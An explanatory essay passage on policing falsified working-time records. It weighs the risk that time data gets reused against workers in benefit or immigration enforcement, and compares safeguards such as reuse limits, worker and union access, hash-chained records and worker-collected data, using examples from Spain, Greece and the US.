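Suppose a falsifying firm has a 5% chance of an unannounced visit, a 20% chance that a worker reports it and a 15% chance that an outside record exposes it. If these chances are independent, the probability of at least one is

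1 − (0.95 × 0.80 × 0.85) = 35.4%

In the original example, that is just enough to make falsifying unprofitable. Without the worker reports, the chance falls to about 19%, and falsifying becomes profitable again. To compensate, the inspectorate would have to raise the chance of an unannounced visit from 5% to about 24%.

Useful outside records include a bank's log of card payments, an alarm company's record of when a shop closed, and hospital admissions. If a restaurant's customers were still paying at 1 a.m., it probably didn't send all its waiters home at 11 p.m. But workers can report things that no outside record contains, such as a manager making them clock out early, so their fear of complaining is a bigger problem when employers control most of the data.

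### Protective data used against workers

A time record that helps a worker recover unpaid wages can also be evidence against her. Suppose a cleaner receives a benefit that falls by 60 cents for every euro she earns. Her employer declares 15 hours a week, but she works 22. At €12 an hour, the seven undeclared hours are worth €84 a week, and the benefits agency could claim it has overpaid her by about €50 a week. Over a year that is about €2,620, which she might have to repay before her employer has paid her anything.

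There seems to be no published case of an inspectorate handing time-card or app data to another agency to use against workers in this way. The closest examples involve other records. The Dutch system SyRI used work records to help find benefit fraud. In 2025, the US government agreed on a procedure for giving taxpayers' addresses to immigration authorities. Many immigrants without legal status had filed tax returns on the understanding that the data would stay confidential, and lawsuits followed.

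An inspection can also reveal a worker's immigration status. Spanish inspectors who found more than 7,800 misclassified Glovo couriers in Madrid also found migrants working without valid permits. The company's penalties of almost €57 million included €5.2 million for visa violations, according to International Employment Lawyer. The couriers did not pay these penalties, but one without a permit is likely to lose the job after such an inspection, even if no immigration officer ever contacts him.

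Immigration agents have also exploited workers' trust in safety officials. In 2005 American agents arrested dozens of construction workers at an air force base in North Carolina after inviting them to a fake OSHA safety meeting billed as compulsory. The agents didn't need data from OSHA, but the incident is still relevant to data sharing because workers who think an inspectorate helps immigration enforcement will avoid it, whether or not they are right.

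Several legal barriers separate labour enforcement from immigration enforcement, but they have gaps. Under EU data protection law, an organisation that collects personal data for one purpose generally can't use it for an incompatible one, but legislation can authorise exceptions. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2013 that records of working hours and breaks are personal data, so these limits apply to them. The ILO's Convention on labour inspection requires that any further duties not interfere with inspectors' main work. This is an argument against making inspectors enforce immigration law, but it doesn't ban them from passing a file to immigration authorities. In the United States, immigration authorities agreed in 2011 to stay away from most workplaces during a labour investigation, but a government can abandon such an agreement more easily than it can repeal a law.

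### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | What it helps prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on reuse | Benefit checks, immigration enforcement and discipline based on protective data | Governments can change the limits, and workers may not trust them |
| Access for workers and unions | Missing or altered hours going unnoticed | Someone has to dare to object |
| Records employers can't alter | Changes made after the event | An entry can be false from the start |
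| Data that workers collect themselves | Dependence on the employer's version | Participants are few and choose themselves |

Limits on reuse should cover the employer as well as the state. A law could, for example, let a contractor use camera footage to stop dangerous work or investigate an accident, but not to discipline someone for moving a chin strap. The agency could wait until the worker has received her back pay before recovering benefits, and recover only the amount that the back pay makes repayable. The cleaner would still owe money, but complaining wouldn't leave her worse off.

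Giving workers access to their records costs little when the records are already digital. Greek employees can see their own entries, so a waiter can notice that his shift was recorded as ending two hours early. Platforms have been less willing to share data. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam ordered Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, to give drivers more information about the data they held and the automated decisions they made. Drivers had to go to court for this information, and few people would do that over one week's missing pay.

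Unions can compare many workers' records, but to do so they have to see individual workers' data. In 2024 Spain's Supreme Court refused to give unions individual salaries from Ericsson's pay register, because the law mentioned only averages. Spanish law does give workers' representatives access to time records, though CEOE, the Spanish employers' confederation, argues that this covers only the start and end of the day. A union could do much of its work with codes instead of names, if each worker could find out their own code.

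Spain's draft decree would require time records to be "secure, intact, traceable and unalterable". The Ministerio de Trabajo planned to set the technical standards in a later order, an approach that the Consejo de Estado criticised because such rules affect a fundamental right. One common technique links the entries in a chain:

codeₙ = H(entryₙ, codeₙ₋₁)

Here H is a function that turns any data into a short code, which changes if even one digit of the data changes. If a manager alters Monday's finishing time, Monday's code and every later code change. An employer who controls the whole system could recalculate all the codes, so the software would also have to send the latest one to the inspectorate or a union each day. An honest correction would go in as a new entry, with the old one still visible.

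Greece's solution is for the state to receive working hours in real time. That makes it harder for employers to change them secretly, but it also creates a government database covering more than two million people, which increases the risk that the data will be reused for other purposes. If the inspectorate held only the daily codes, the hours would stay with the employer until an inspector asked for them. The inspectorate would then have much less to pass on to other agencies, but also less data for its risk model.

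Neither design stops a worker from entering false hours under pressure, so some evidence has to come from outside the employer's system. In 2011 the US Labor Department released a phone app in which workers could record their own hours. In 2020, after the American company Shipt changed how it calculated pay, its delivery workers sent screenshots of their earnings to a researcher, who found that about 40% of the participants were earning less. Workers who suspected a pay cut were more likely to take part, so the figure may not apply to all of Shipt's workers, but it was enough to justify asking the company for its own data.

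Workers need to be careful with such tools, because an app that records where they work can also record where they live. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Food delivery service Glovo*, researchers who examined Glovo's rider app found that it sent a rider's location, phone number and email to two companies not listed in its privacy policy, even when the rider was off shift. A workers' app would be safer if it kept the data on the phone until the worker decided to share it.

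### Employers' objections

Small firms object most to the cost. CONPYMES, a Spanish association of small businesses, told the government that a digital time record would cost €50 to €400 per user a year, and that a firm with ten workers could spend up to €12,000. Those figures don't match, since ten users at €400 each come to €4,000. The government estimates a cost of €55.40 per worker a year. For small and medium-sized firms, it expects an average of €441 in the first year and €291 a year after that.

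Even if the government is right about the average cost, a farm with no internet coverage or a care company whose staff work in clients' homes could pay much more. Several business groups asked for a free public app modelled on the tax agency's invoicing software, and the economy ministry also suggested a public system. This would resolve most of the cost objection for small firms with ordinary shifts. But the state would then run the software as well as inspect the records, which makes it more important to limit how the records can be reused.

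The other main objection is confidentiality. Spanish consultancies, whose staff often work on clients' premises, said that opening their networks to inspectors could expose clients' information. The steel industry's association warned that remote access could make company systems less secure. These are real risks, but inspectors don't need to enter a company's network to check working hours. The employer could export the hours to a separate, secure server that logs everyone who opens them.

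Singapore allows for similar objections to cameras, but only at the specific spot where the problem arises. A contractor can leave a camera out there for reasons of privacy, security or intellectual property, and must keep written reasons on site for inspectors. A contractor working next to occupied flats, for example, should first try pointing the cameras away from the windows. The same approach could work for time records, exempting a fishing boat that has no signal but not the company's office on shore.
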